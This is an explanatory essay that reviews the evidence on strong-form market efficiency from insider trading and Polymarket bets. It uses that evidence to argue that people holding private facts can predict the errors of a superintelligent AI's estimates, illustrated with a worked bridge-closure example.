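# Strong-form market efficiency, insider information and what humans still know better than AI

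## Market efficiency and efficient agents

The efficient-market hypothesis is that the prices of traded assets already reflect the available information about them, so nobody can use that information to earn unusually high returns. Eugene Fama's *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970) gave the hypothesis its standard form. The strongest version covers private information, meaning facts relevant to an asset's value that one party knows and the market does not, such as a merger known only to the two companies' boards. Real markets are not efficient in this sense, since company insiders profit from what they know. Weaker versions, which cover only public information, fit the evidence much better.

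Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the dangers of advanced AI, used the efficient-market hypothesis to describe how a person should regard the estimates of a machine far more intelligent than any human. He argued that the person should treat them roughly as an economist treats the price of a heavily traded share. The estimates may well be wrong, but the person cannot predict in which direction. This advice may or may not hold for someone who knows something the machine does not. Finance has studied this kind of private information for more than half a century.

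### How trading moves a price

Suppose nobody in finance has heard of Super Mario, and Nintendo shares sell for a dollar. One hedge fund learns about the game, works out that the shares are worth far more, and starts buying. Soon nobody is willing to sell for a dollar, so the fund has to offer more, and it keeps buying until the price is close to what it thinks a share is worth. By then the fund has made its money and the price reflects what it knew, so a second fund that discovers Super Mario a week later can't profit from the discovery. The example comes from *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page also describes an uncle who buys Nintendo stock at $14.81 because he enjoyed the game, without considering whether the seller might have heard of it too.

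No single trader in this process needs to understand the whole economy. In *Eugene Fama*, a talk on his Chicago colleague's work, Cochrane (2013) compared market efficiency to natural selection because both are simple principles with many consequences. One consequence of market efficiency is that professional fund managers should do no better than monkeys throwing darts at a list of shares. Cochrane found this surprising because experienced professionals beat amateurs in most fields, and he attributed the exception to ruthless competition among traders.

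A fact can affect the price only if someone who knows it trades on it or reveals it to someone who does.

### Abnormal returns

Investors can make money in a good year without knowing anything that others don't. Risky shares also pay more on average than safe ones, because investors want compensation for the risk. Researchers therefore look for an abnormal return, which is a return above what a stated model of risk predicts.

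MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out the usual calculation. The researcher first estimates how a share normally moves with the market as a whole, using a stretch of past data, and then subtracts that normal return from the actual one:

abnormal return = R − (α + β·Rₘ)

R is the share's return over the period and Rₘ is the market's. β measures how strongly the share responds to the market, and α is the average return the share earns apart from the market's movements. If a share has an α of zero and a β of 1.2, its normal return is 1.2% on a day when the market rises 1%. If the share rises 3% that day, its abnormal return is 1.8%, which a researcher would try to trace to some piece of news.

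Every test of market efficiency also tests a model of what investors ought to earn, so its result is only as good as that model. Fama calls this the joint hypothesis problem in his memoir, *My Life in Finance*. For example, Cochrane pointed out that when share prices are high relative to dividends, returns over the next seven years are reliably low, and when prices are low, later returns are high. Fama reads this pattern as a reward for risk that grows in bad times, when few people are willing to hold shares. Others read it as irrational optimism and pessimism, or as the effect of indebted funds having to sell after losses. Return data alone do not settle the matter.

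### The fair-game condition

Fama began from the phrase that prices "fully reflect" available information, and immediately complained that it was too general to test. To give it content he wrote Φₜ for the set of information that prices are supposed to reflect at time t. He then defined the excess return on an asset over the next period as the actual return minus the return to expect given that information:

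zₜ₊₁ = rₜ₊₁ − E(rₜ₊₁ | Φₜ)

Here r is the return, E stands for the expected value (the average over all the ways things might turn out, weighted by their probability), and the vertical bar means "given". The market is efficient with respect to Φₜ if

E(zₜ₊₁ | Φₜ) = 0

The second equation means that a person who knows everything in Φₜ, and nothing more, should expect an excess return of zero. Fama took the term "fair game" for this from probability theory. The expected return in the formula is the one the market sets as the fair reward for holding the asset. Otherwise, the second equation would follow from the first by arithmetic alone and would be true of any market.

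Any trading rule that uses only Φₜ sets how much money to put into each asset. The rule's total excess return is the sum of those amounts, each multiplied by that asset's z. Since every z has an expected value of zero given Φₜ, so does the total.

The condition concerns only averages. Prices can still rise over time, because investors expect some return for waiting and for bearing risk. A share can also go up on most days, because, as If Anyone Builds It's *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* explains, a high chance of a small rise can balance a low chance of a larger fall. Today's price is then still the best available guess about tomorrow's, and a person who bets on a rise every morning will win often but gain nothing on average.

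### One announcement, three information sets

Whether a market counts as efficient depends on what information Φ includes. Fama sorted the tests of efficiency into three classes by the information each one uses, building on a distinction he credited to Harry Roberts. A single announcement can show how the three classes differ.

In a hypothetical example, a company's finance director sees on Monday that the quarter's figures are far better than analysts have forecast. The company will publish them on Thursday morning. Its shares trade at $50 on Monday but would be worth $54 to anyone who had seen the figures. The example ignores movements in the market as a whole.

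In the weak form, Φ contains only past prices. If the market is efficient only in this sense, studying a chart of the share price will not help anyone, but reading the announcement might. If the price has only reached $51 by Thursday afternoon, for example, someone who reads the figures and buys then will earn an abnormal return as it climbs the rest of the way. Someone who looks only at the chart cannot tell this one-dollar rise from any other, and on average such rises are not followed by abnormal returns.

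In the semi-strong form, Φ contains all public information, so the price rises to $54 as soon as the figures are published. Someone who reads them on Thursday and buys at $54 earns an ordinary return from then on. The finance director who bought at $50 on Monday has gained 8%, and no model of risk accounts for that gain.

Under strong-form efficiency, prices also reflect private information, including what the director saw. The price would already be $54 on Monday, while the figures were still confidential, and Thursday's announcement would not move it. Nobody, including the director, would profit from private information.

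MacKinlay studied how share prices responded to 600 quarterly earnings announcements made between 1989 and 1993 by the thirty companies in the Dow Jones Industrial index. He counted an announcement as good news if earnings beat the average analyst forecast by more than 2.5%. For the 189 good-news announcements, the shares had already gained about 1% in abnormal returns over the previous twenty trading days. They gained another 0.965% on the day of the announcement and 0.251% the next day, probably because some companies reported after the exchange had closed. They hardly moved over the rest of the following month. The 238 bad-news announcements showed a similar pattern in reverse, with a fall of 0.679% on the day and then only a slight recovery, which MacKinlay found statistically insignificant.

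This is roughly what semi-strong efficiency predicts, although these were thirty of the most closely watched companies in the world, where one would expect prices to adjust quickly. The jump on the day also counts against the strong form, even without evidence of who traded on what information. People inside each company had the figures before publication, so if prices had already reflected everything they knew, prices would not have moved when the figures came out.

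Fama described full efficiency as an extreme hypothesis that nobody should take as literally true. He thought the strong form was most useful as a benchmark for measuring how far real markets depart from it. In 1970 he found no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms.

### Agents whose errors an observer cannot predict

Yudkowsky's version of the idea replaces the market with an agent and the trader with an observer. His definition, in Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that he helped to write, is that an agent is epistemically efficient relative to you, within some domain, if you cannot predict any directional bias in its estimates there. Write A for the agent's estimate of some quantity, Y for the true value, and I for everything the observer knows, including the estimate itself. The definition then takes nearly the same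 shape as Fama's:

E(Y − A | I) = 0

When the left-hand side is not zero, the observer has found a predictable error, which is a gap between outcome and estimate whose direction the observer expects before the outcome is known.

His example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. No superintelligence could know that number exactly, so its estimate will be off, but a person should not expect to know in advance that the estimate will be, say, 10% too high. The *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* page uses advanced aliens and the Sun instead. Somebody reasons that the aliens will probably overlook how light hydrogen atoms are and therefore guess low. If a human can think of that, so can the aliens, and they will have already allowed for it.

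An agent is epistemically efficient relative to an observer if the observer cannot tell which way the agent's estimates are wrong. It is instrumentally efficient if the observer cannot think of a strategy that would serve the agent's goals better than the one it chose. Private information affects estimates first, so the rest of the discussion is about epistemic efficiency.

An agent is efficient only relative to an observer and within a domain. A forecaster can be efficient relative to a schoolchild but not a specialist, or about the weather but not elections. The agent must be so much better than the observer that, when they disagree, the observer does best to doubt their own analysis. A moderately stronger chess player does not meet this standard, because they win most games but still make blunders that the weaker player correctly recognizes.

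Yudkowsky reserves the unqualified word "efficient" for an agent that has this standing, in both its beliefs and its strategies, relative to all of humanity and in every domain. This is a very strong property because, as he notes, the agent must always be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that a human or human institution uses. In the comments below the entry, one person objected that few arguments about superintelligence rest on anything so strong, and that the safety problem does not change in kind when a machine becomes smarter than people in every way. The commenter wrote that the only change at that point is how hard it becomes for humans to do anything useful. Someone replied, conceding that the assumption is often stronger than the conclusion requires.

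### Wrong, but in no direction anyone can name

Economists have spent decades explaining that an efficient market can be badly mistaken. In Cochrane's example, a crash that nobody could have foreseen is consistent with efficiency, but steady profits without risk would not be. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that people would have argued less if economists had spoken of "inexploitable" prices.

In an early study, Fama and three co-authors followed 940 stock splits on the New York Stock Exchange between 1927 and 1959. Investors tended to take a split as a sign that higher dividends were coming, and they bid up the shares in the months before it. In 672 cases, the company's dividend then grew faster than the exchange average. In the other 268 it did not, and shares whose dividends disappointed fell sharply over the next few months. Yet across all 940 there was almost no net movement after the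 split. The price was wrong about many individual companies, but someone who knew only that a split had taken place could not have profited from those errors.

The parallel between prices and estimates is imperfect because investors check a price against later prices, which may also be mistaken. In a debate that Knowledge at Wharton reported, the economist Richard Thaler told Burton Malkiel, a defender of efficient markets, that prices can be unpredictable and still "very wrong" about what a company is worth. Malkiel accepted that bubbles happen but answered that markets always return to realistic prices. The only check on an estimate of the number of atoms in a star is the actual number. The estimate also carries no reward for risk that could be mistaken for an error. The claim of efficiency is therefore in some ways clearer for an agent's estimates than for prices.

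Both cases assume that the observer has no relevant information that the market or the agent lacks. Yudkowsky illustrates scepticism about claims to predict an efficient agent's errors with a supposed secret for predicting 10% moves in the shares of S&P 500 companies "using public information". The finance director with Monday's figures is making no such claim. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* sets a similar condition: two minds converge on the same predictions as they improve, provided they start from the same information. The hydrogen example meets that condition, since the human who worries about light atoms has no fact about the star that the superintelligence lacks, and an efficient agent can copy any correction that rests on reasoning alone. But people do have facts of other kinds, about what they want, what they mean to do next and what is happening around them. This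 leaves open whether an observer with private information that the agent lacks can predict the agent's errors.

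## What insiders' profits show about strong-form efficiency

Researchers test strong-form efficiency by checking whether people who hold private information earn abnormal returns on their trades. Such trades are hard to observe because it is generally illegal in the United States to trade on important confidential information about a company, and people who do it try to hide it. But insiders may trade their own company's shares at other times, and a 1934 law requires them to report these trades to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. The law counts senior officers, all directors and anyone who owns more than a tenth of the shares as insiders. Most research on insiders' profits uses these reports, so it covers only trades that insiders were willing to declare.

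### Two early exceptions

Fama's 1970 review treated the strong form as an extreme benchmark and described two exceptions to it. One was specialists, the dealers who handled trading in particular shares on the New York Stock Exchange. Investors left limit orders with them, instructions to buy if the price fell to a certain level or to sell if it rose to one. Niederhoffer and Osborne, in *Market Making and Reversal on the Stock Exchange* (1966), pointed out that only the specialist could see the unfilled orders, and that specialists apparently made money from this. A specialist holding many orders to buy at $49, for example, would know that the price was unlikely to fall much below that for the moment.

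The other exception came from Myron Scholes's 1969 doctoral thesis, which studied sales of large blocks of existing shares. On average the share price fell by 1% to 2%. Larger blocks did not cause larger falls, so Scholes concluded that investors were reacting to the sale as bad news about the company, not to the extra supply of shares. By far the largest falls came when the seller was the company or one of its officers. Other investors usually did not know who was selling, and officers had six days to report a sale, by which time the price had finished adjusting. Fama thought this was good evidence for semi-strong efficiency, but that it also showed officers sometimes knew important things about their companies that the public did not.

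### Insiders and the outsiders who follow them

Jaffe, in *Special Information and Insider Trading* (1974), studied share prices after periods of heavy insider trading. Such studies use rules like counting a share as an insider purchase if at least three insiders bought it in a month and none sold. Jaffe calculated normal returns using the capital asset pricing model (CAPM), in which differences between shares' expected returns depend only on β, their sensitivity to the market. Copying heavy insider trading earned an abnormal return of about 5% over the next eight months.

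Few economists were surprised that insiders knew more than the market. But Jaffe also found that outsiders could profit from insiders' trades for up to eight months after the reports came out. Because the reports were public, this result contradicted the semi-strong form as well.

Seyhun offered an explanation in *Insiders' Profits, Costs of Trading, and Market Efficiency* (1986). Using trades from 1975 to 1981, he found that shares gained about 4.3% in abnormal returns over the 300 days after insiders bought them, and lost about 2.2% after insiders sold. He did not find that outsiders could profit from the reports of these trades. Insiders' trades are more often purchases in small companies and sales in large ones, so an outsider who copies them tends to buy small companies and sell large ones. Small companies' shares also tend to return more than the CAPM predicts, and large companies'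 shares less. The outsider's gain is therefore abnormal by the CAPM's measure even if the insiders knew nothing. In his second review of the field, in 1991, Fama thought this explained Jaffe's result.

Rozeff and Zaman (1988) reached a similar conclusion. When they allowed for company size and the ratio of earnings to share price, outsiders' profits fell by half, and an assumed trading cost of 2% eliminated the rest. Insiders still made about 3% a year after paying the same cost.

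This is the joint hypothesis problem, and it also affects research on professional investors. Ippolito (1989) compared 143 mutual funds with a CAPM benchmark for 1965 to 1984 and found that they beat it by 0.83% a year. Elton and three colleagues (1991) studied mutual funds over the same years, but with a benchmark that also included bonds and smaller companies' shares, and found that the funds fell short of it by 1.1% a year. Whether fund managers appeared to have private information worth their fees therefore depended on the benchmark. Fama found the second result more reliable, but thought the evidence for any particular model of returns was too weak to support strong conclusions.

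### What insiders earn on their own trades

Studies of heavy insider trading examine whether outsiders would profit from following it. In *Estimating the Returns to Insider Trading* (2003), Jeng, Metrick and Zeckhauser instead measured how much the insiders themselves made, using 208,055 purchases and 350,174 sales that officers and directors had reported between 1975 and 1996. They imagined a fund that bought every share the insiders bought, on the same day, and held it for six months. They chose six months because American insiders who buy and sell within a shorter period must give the profit to the company. A second imaginary fund held all the shares the insiders had sold.

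The purchase fund returned 26.3% a year, against 15.6% for the market. Part of the difference came from the kinds of shares insiders like to buy, such as those of small companies and those that are cheap relative to the company's book value. Economists disagree about the right model of risk, so Jeng and colleagues tried three. The abnormal return was 0.68% a month under the CAPM, 0.52% under a model that also allowed for company size, cheapness and recent price trends, and 0.53% when they compared each purchase with a group of similar shares. The lowest of these is more than 6% a year.

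The timing of these returns is hard to explain as a reward for some risk that insiders take on and all three models miss. Such a reward should build up fairly steadily for as long as the insider holds the shares, but about a quarter of the returns came in the first five trading days and half in the first month. Fama made a related point in 1991 about studies of single announcements. An average share returns about 0.04% a day, so when the price of a takeover target jumps by more than 15% in three days, it hardly matters which model of normal returns the researcher uses.

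By contrast, the shares insiders sold went on to perform about as well as the market, with no significant abnormal return over the six months under any of the three models. Insiders may still sometimes see bad news coming, but many of their sales have other reasons. Executives receive much of their pay in shares, and many sell because they need the money or don't want to keep all of it in one company.

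### Routine and opportunistic traders

An insider who has private information may therefore trade for reasons unrelated to it. *Decoding Inside Information* (Cohen, Malloy and Pomorski, 2012) separates these trades from informed ones by checking whether the insider trades in a regular pattern. It gives the example of two directors of the same company, with their names changed. Mr Smith traded every April. When he sold shares in April 1997, the price rose by 3.2% over the next month. Mr Johnson, whose trades followed no pattern, sold in December. Over the next month, the company announced that it was still losing customers, news came out that a state government was formally investigating it, and the shares fell by 12.6%.

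Cohen and colleagues applied the same distinction to trades from 1986 to 2007. They looked only at insiders who had traded in each of the previous three years. Anyone who had traded in the same calendar month three years running counted as a routine trader, and everyone else counted as opportunistic. They assigned these labels before looking at an insider's later trades, so hindsight could not affect the labels. The rule is crude, but companies often pay bonuses in the same month each year, and an insider who wants to avoid suspicion may sell on a regular schedule. Routine traders made 55% of the trades.

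Cohen and colleagues calculated the returns of a hypothetical investor who each month bought the shares opportunistic traders had just bought and bet against those they had just sold. After adjustment for five sources of risk, this investor earned 0.82% a month. An investor who followed the routine traders in the same way lost 0.20% a month, which was not significantly different from zero.

Opportunistic sales predicted lower returns, unlike the sales in Jeng and colleagues' data. Prices also kept moving in the insiders' favour for about six months and did not reverse afterwards. They probably would have reversed if the insiders had only pushed the price around by trading. Opportunistic trades were also followed by more news. The average company had 4.8 news events a month, including analysts' forecasts and management announcements. When opportunistic trading was one standard deviation (a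 common measure of spread) higher than usual, there was about one more event the next month. Routine trading did not predict such an increase.

Cohen and colleagues found that insiders' opportunistic trades predicted news best when they were made by people who lived in the state where the company had its headquarters but were not its chief executive, chief financial officer or chairman. These insiders tended to have been with the company for longer. Their companies tended to operate in few states, sell many different products and have weak governance, which may make it easier for someone on the spot to learn things that outsiders can't, and to trade on them.

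This finding reflects how insiders used their knowledge, and a chief executive may know just as much but be more careful about trading on it. The local insiders were also not very junior, since the reporting law covers only officers, directors and large shareholders. An accounts clerk who saw the quarterly figures early would not appear in the data.

The study also reopened the argument about whether outsiders can profit from insiders' reported trades. Half of the trades were reported to the SEC within three days, and the results were virtually the same when Cohen and colleagues started measuring returns on the eleventh day of the following month, by which time the reports were public. They controlled for company size, so Seyhun's explanation does not apply. But the 82 basis points only just passed the usual test of statistical significance, and an investor would have had to pay to rearrange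 the whole portfolio every month.

Biggerstaff, Cicero and Wintoki argue in *Insider trading patterns* (2020) that many of the routine traders were also using private information. An insider who expects bad news in the distant future can sell a little each month until it comes out. These sales may look routine, and the price may even rise while they continue, so a study that treats each month separately won't capture the fall at the end. Biggerstaff and colleagues grouped consecutive months of trading and measured returns from the end of each sequence. In the month after a run of sales ended, the shares had an abnormal return of about −1.3%, and the pattern also held for traders whom Cohen and colleagues would have called routine.

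Biggerstaff and colleagues found that the abnormal return was still −1.47% when measured from the end of the first month of selling, before most of the sales had taken place. They use this to answer the objection that these insiders were selling because they needed the money, and stopped when they heard bad news so as not to break the law. If their answer is right, insiders use private information more often than the calendar rule suggests.

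### Large and small companies

The evidence is mixed on whether insiders' profits come mostly from small companies, which fewer analysts follow. Jeng and colleagues found no significant difference between purchases in small and large companies, and both Cohen and colleagues and Biggerstaff and colleagues found that insiders' trades predicted returns in both groups. However, the 82 basis points came from a portfolio that weighted companies by market value. When Cohen and colleagues gave every company the same weight, so that small ones counted for more, the figure rose to 180.

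Results from Britain are less favourable to insiders. Between 2005 and 2015, shares in the country's 350 largest listed companies did no better than the market in the twenty trading days after directors bought them. Shares that directors sold fell by about 0.75% relative to the market, much less than the usual cost of buying and selling shares.

Trading costs would stop an investor from making money from a movement that small, but it still counts against the strong form in its strict sense. Someone who knows that the price is about 0.75% too high can predict the direction of the market's error. Insiders in large companies may therefore still have an information advantage, but a smaller one.

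### Bets on secret decisions

Since 2024, researchers have had a new source of evidence in Polymarket, an online market where people bet on real events. A typical contract pays $1 if, say, one country attacks another by a certain date, and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 17 cents implies a probability of about 17%. Many of these contracts settle within days, so the researcher's choice of risk model matters much less. Every trade is public, but traders use pseudonyms, so a researcher can see exactly when somebody bet and how much they won, but not who they are or what they knew.

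Shortly before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, six new accounts bought contracts that would pay out if an attack happened by that date. Some of the contracts cost as little as 10 cents, and the accounts made about $1.2 million in total. One account placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) describes this and several similar cases, including a trader who made over $1 million by predicting Google's list of the year's top searches and another who bet on Taylor Swift's engagement in the days before she announced it.

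To find out how common such trades were, Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 Polymarket contracts from February 2024 to February 2026. They gave each pairing of an account with a contract a score that combined five signals:

- how large the bet was compared with other people's bets
- how large it was compared with the same account's other bets
- how profitable it was
- how soon before the event it came
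- how consistently the account bet in one direction

Mitts and Ofir scored pairings of traders and events because an insider may know about one event and nothing about the next. Their screen flagged 210,718 pairings, in which the traders won 69.9% of the time, far more often than chance would explain. They estimated the unusual profits at about $143 million.

Profit is one of the five signals, so the flagged bets would include many winners even if nobody had inside information. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, notes that the screen does not explicitly separate skill from luck. Mitts and Ofir concede that some of the patterns may be coincidences, and that a suspicious-looking bet may be a hedge against another position. They still call $143 million a lower bound, because the screen ignores bets under $500 and misses insiders who deliberately bet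 small. That is true only if the insider profits it misses exceed the lucky winnings it includes.

Gomez-Cram and colleagues (2026), whose work Nechepurenko describes, tried to separate skill from luck. For each Polymarket account that had bet on at least ten events, they replayed its history 10,000 times, keeping each bet's size and timing but picking its side at random. They called an account skilled if its real profit beat at least 95% of the replays. About 3% of all accounts passed, and 44% of those that passed on one set of events passed again on another.

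But as Nechepurenko points out, someone who is good at judging basketball games would pass this test, as would someone with access to military secrets. A person who used a single secret once would not qualify for it. To find such people, Gomez-Cram and colleagues looked for new accounts that bet heavily on one event and then became inactive. They flagged 1,950 accounts but did not report how many were false alarms.

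The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) looked at long shots, which it defined as bets of at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. If prices were right, such bets should win at most 35% of the time. Of all 66,425 long shots on contracts that settled between January 2021 and March 2026, 14% won. The win rate was 23.5% for bets on elections and 52% for bets on military and defence matters.

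The Collective lists several innocent explanations for a high success rate, including luck and pricing mistakes. Long shots did well in the 2024 US presidential election, for example, because the market had underestimated Donald Trump's chances. The Collective therefore checked whether wins were spread evenly across accounts, as one would expect if the market had got the odds wrong. Of the accounts that bet on long shots involving decisions by armies, governments and central banks, 18% were right at least 90% of the time. For elections and other outcomes the public decides, where hardly anyone can have inside knowledge, the share was 11%. An account with a single lucky bet counts as right every time, so only the gap between 18% and 11% means much.

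The timing of bets also suggested that some traders had inside information. In the last twelve hours before military contracts closed, winning long-shot bets outnumbered losing ones in five of the six two-hour periods. But a contract can stay open after the event, so some of the winners may just have read the news quickly.

The 52% figure also covers fewer separate events than bets, because several bets can depend on the same event. In June 2025, Polymarket had separate contracts on whether the United States would strike Iran by Saturday, by Sunday and by Monday. The strike came on Saturday, so all three paid out, and nineteen long shots worth $164,292 won together. A few surprises like this can raise the success rate for all military bets. Anyone who read the public signs of an attack better than other traders would also have won.

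Trading data alone can't show what a trader knew. In April 2026, however, American prosecutors charged an army master sergeant with using classified information about that January's operation in Venezuela to make $409,881 from thirteen Polymarket trades. It was the first federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. According to Nechepurenko, one of the accounts that Gomez-Cram and colleagues flagged made the same profit, to the dollar, as the indictment alleges. The charge is unproven, and one match is little evidence about the other 1,949 accounts. But the match suggests that at least some of the suspicious trades came from people with access to secrets.

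### How far the advantage reaches

Few people can beat the market in this way, and only on certain subjects and for a limited time. Professional investors mostly cannot, although they have money for research and contacts throughout the business world. In 1970 Fama drew on Michael Jensen's study of 115 mutual funds over the ten years to 1964. After fees and sales charges, investors ended up with about 15% less than they would have had in a simple portfolio of the same risk. Even with all the estimated costs added back, the funds did almost exactly as well as that portfolio. Private information or better reasoning about public facts would have shown up in these returns, but there was no sign of either. By 1991 Fama accepted that some stock analysts also had private information, but prices mostly changed little after their recommendations.

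Company insiders do not know everything about their companies' future. In Cohen and colleagues' data, opportunistic purchases predicted how the share price would react to the next month's earnings announcements and forecasts, but not how it would react to mergers or new share issues. There was also little sign that insiders' trades predicted changes in employment or inventories over the year. On Polymarket, long-shot bets on what an individual politician would say or do won 14.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for long-shot bets on decisions by institutions. The Collective had only 422 of the bets on individual politicians to analyze, but it suggests that a personal choice may be hard to predict even for people with inside knowledge.

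The advantage is also temporary. Jeng and colleagues found no abnormal returns more than six months after a purchase, and the trader who bet 71 minutes before the news from Iran had about an hour to use whatever they knew.

Most insiders make very little from what they know. *Perks or Peanuts*, a working paper on insiders' profits in dollars, puts the median profit at $464 a year above a normal return. Outsiders lose even less, because insiders made only about 0.03% of all purchases in Jeng and colleagues' data. Someone selling $10,000 of shares should have been willing to pay about 10 cents to avoid selling to an insider. Fama thought in 1970 that market efficiency was a good approximation for most investors, and the later evidence on insiders gives most investors little reason to disagree, though the approximation is poor for a finance director in the week before results come out.

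## How private information makes an agent's errors predictable

A finance director who sees the quarter's figures early can often predict which way the share price will move without being cleverer than the market. Similarly, people who reason much less well than a superhuman AI might sometimes be able to predict its errors because they know a fact it doesn't. Yudkowsky's argument that nobody can predict such an agent's errors works only if the person and the agent have the same facts, and it is easy to miss where the argument assumes this.

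### Why a human correction should fail

In Arbital's example of the atoms in a star, the superintelligence can already apply any correction that a person thinks of. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A person who predicts that the agent's estimate is too high must have reached that prediction by some line of thought.
2. The agent can follow every line of thought that a person can.
3. An agent that finds its own estimate too high will lower it.
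4. So the error will be gone before the agent gives its estimate.

The second premise is demanding because it fails if a person can consider even one useful hypothesis that the agent cannot. The third premise already fails for some powerful agents. For example, a company's share price often rises as soon as it fires its chief executive or abandons some other mistake that many investors had recognized for years. According to Arbital, the mistake persisted because the investors had no way to profit from correcting it.

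Even if both premises hold, reasoning depends on the facts it starts from. Someone who thinks "the bridge is closed, so the trip will take longer than the app predicts" combines a fact that the agent may not have with an inference that any competent agent could make, and the second premise covers only the inference.

A commenter on the Arbital entry turned the argument into a proof by contradiction that superintelligences are efficient at all tasks. The commenter assumed that an AI will not knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias it knew about, and that superintelligences are by definition better than humans at predicting the errors that remain in their own predictions. If a human could predict one of these errors, the superintelligence could predict it too and would already have corrected it, so the error could not exist.

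The weak point in the proof is the word "better", because the proof needs the superintelligence to do at least as well as the human in every case, not just on average. A doctor who gets 90% of diagnoses right is better than one who gets 70% right, but the second may still catch a few cases that the first misses. A very capable mind could plausibly meet the proof's requirement when both sides have the same facts. When the human has a relevant private fact, the mind can fail to meet it, however capable it is. One could make the requirement part of the definition of superintelligence, but then no machine would qualify until it had everybody's private information.

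### A perfect reasoner with a fact missing

The same point in symbols needs only one addition to the notation used for Yudkowsky's definition. Let X be everything the agent knows and Y the quantity it is estimating, and write f(X) for its estimate. If the agent reasons perfectly, f(X) is the expected value of Y given X, and so

E[Y − f(X) | X] = 0

Someone who knows only what is in X cannot predict which way the estimate is wrong. They would have to work out any correction from X, and the agent has already taken all of X into account.

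Now bring in an observer who also knows a private fact, Z. For this person the expected error is

E[Y − f(X) | X, Z] = E[Y | X, Z] − E[Y | X]

The right-hand side is how much learning Z changes the expected value of Y. Whenever this is not zero, the observer can predict an error, even if the agent reasoned well. Both equations can hold for the same agent at the same time.

A small example shows how. A trip across town takes 28 minutes, or 48 when a bridge is closed and drivers have to go round. The bridge is closed one day in ten, in no pattern that anyone has found. The agent knows all of this but has no information about today, so its estimate is

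0.9 × 28 + 0.1 × 48 = 30 minutes

No trip takes 30 minutes, so the agent's estimate is wrong every day. But a person who knows only the same statistics can't improve the estimate by raising or lowering it. Adding a few minutes would make it more accurate on the rare bad days but less accurate on all the others, and the expected error would no longer be zero.

A resident can see the bridge from her window. When it is closed, she predicts that the trip will take 18 minutes longer than the agent's estimate, and when it is open, 2 minutes less. She is right every time, yet the agent's average error is still zero, because for every day it underestimates by 18 minutes, there are nine when it overestimates by 2. Whenever an agent has reasoned correctly from X, the errors that someone predicts using Z must average out to zero over all the values that Z might have taken, weighted by their probability.

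The agent's average record is perfect, so nobody could discover the resident's advantage from it. They would have to compare the agent's errors on days when the bridge was open with its errors on days when it was closed, and they would need her information to tell which days were which. Statistical tests for human expertise use a similar comparison, checking whether an expert's judgments still help to predict outcomes after an algorithm has used everything in its data.

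### When the private fact is unreliable

Most private information is less certain than a clear view of a bridge. Suppose the resident lives further away and judges from the traffic whether the bridge is closed. Her report is right on 80% of open days and 80% of closed days.

Over 100 days, the bridge is closed on 10, and she correctly reports 8 of those closures. It is open on the other 90, but she mistakenly reports it closed on 18 of them. She therefore reports 26 closures, of which 8, or about 31%, are real. When she reports a closure, the expected trip is about 34 minutes, and the agent's expected error is about +4 minutes.

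| What the resident has to go on | Share of days | Expected trip (minutes) | Expected error of the agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees that the bridge is closed | 10% | 48 | +18 |
| Sees that the bridge is open | 90% | 28 | −2 |
| 80% reliable report of "closed" | 26% | 34.2 | +4.2 |
| 80% reliable report of "open" | 74% | 28.5 | −1.5 |

She still has an information advantage, but it has shrunk by more than three quarters, and she could easily misuse it. Closures are rare, so many of her reports of them are false alarms. If she forgets this, she might assume that because she is right 80% of the time, a report of "closed" means the bridge has an 80% chance of being closed. That would put the expected trip at 44 minutes.

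Her estimate of 44 would be worse than the agent's 30, even though she knows something relevant that the agent doesn't. A common score for estimates is average squared error, which penalizes large misses heavily, and lower is better. On days when she reports a closure, the agent's estimate scores about 102 and hers about 182. An estimate of 34 would score about 85. Her private information helps only if she reasons well enough to use it, and the agent would reason better than she does if it had her report.

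Because the resident's report is unreliable, the agent's most likely error and its average error can be in opposite directions. On 18 of the 26 days when the resident reports a closure, the bridge is open, the trip takes 28 minutes and the agent's estimate is slightly too high. On the other 8 days the estimate is too low by a much larger amount, so on average it is too low. Fama warned, in discussing share prices, that the expected value is only one way to summarize a range of possible outcomes and that the general idea of efficiency gives it no special importance. The expected value suits a person who cares about the total number of minutes lost over many trips. Someone who only wanted to bet on whether today's trip would take more or less than 30 minutes should bet on less, whatever the resident reports.

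### Better facts and better reasoning

The resident has an information advantage because she predicts the agent's errors from a fact it lacks. She would have an inference advantage if she drew better conclusions than the agent from facts they both had. Finance researchers have trouble telling the two apart because both lead to unusual profits. In reviewing the evidence on mutual funds, Fama noted that a fund manager's "special information" might be exclusive access to some fact or keener insight into what public facts implied, so he did not regard studies of mutual funds as strict tests of the strong form.

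Philosophers have made the same distinction when asking whom to believe. Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, distinguished database-experts, who deserve trust because they have more information, from analyst-experts, who deserve it because they are good at judging what a given body of evidence supports. A very advanced AI could be an analyst-expert on every subject and a database-expert on most, and still not know whether a particular bridge was open.

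How should a person treat an adviser who reasons better but lacks a relevant fact? In the main example of Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, a weather forecaster thinks the chance of rain is only 5%, but does not know that the person listening to her has secretly been seeding the clouds. The listener should not adopt her 5%, and should not ignore her either. He should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. In symbols, if P is the listener's probability, P′ the forecaster's and H the claim that it will rain, then

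P(H | the forecaster's probabilities are P′) = P′(H | Z)

where Z is whatever the listener knows and the forecaster does not. Elga calls an adviser whom one treats in this way a guru, and keeps the word "expert" for an adviser whose opinion one simply adopts. The rule would have saved the resident from her mistake. The right answer to a report of "closed" is the estimate that the agent would give if it had the report, which is 34 minutes. She may find that hard to work out in her head, and the obvious solution is to tell the agent, although that also ends her advantage.

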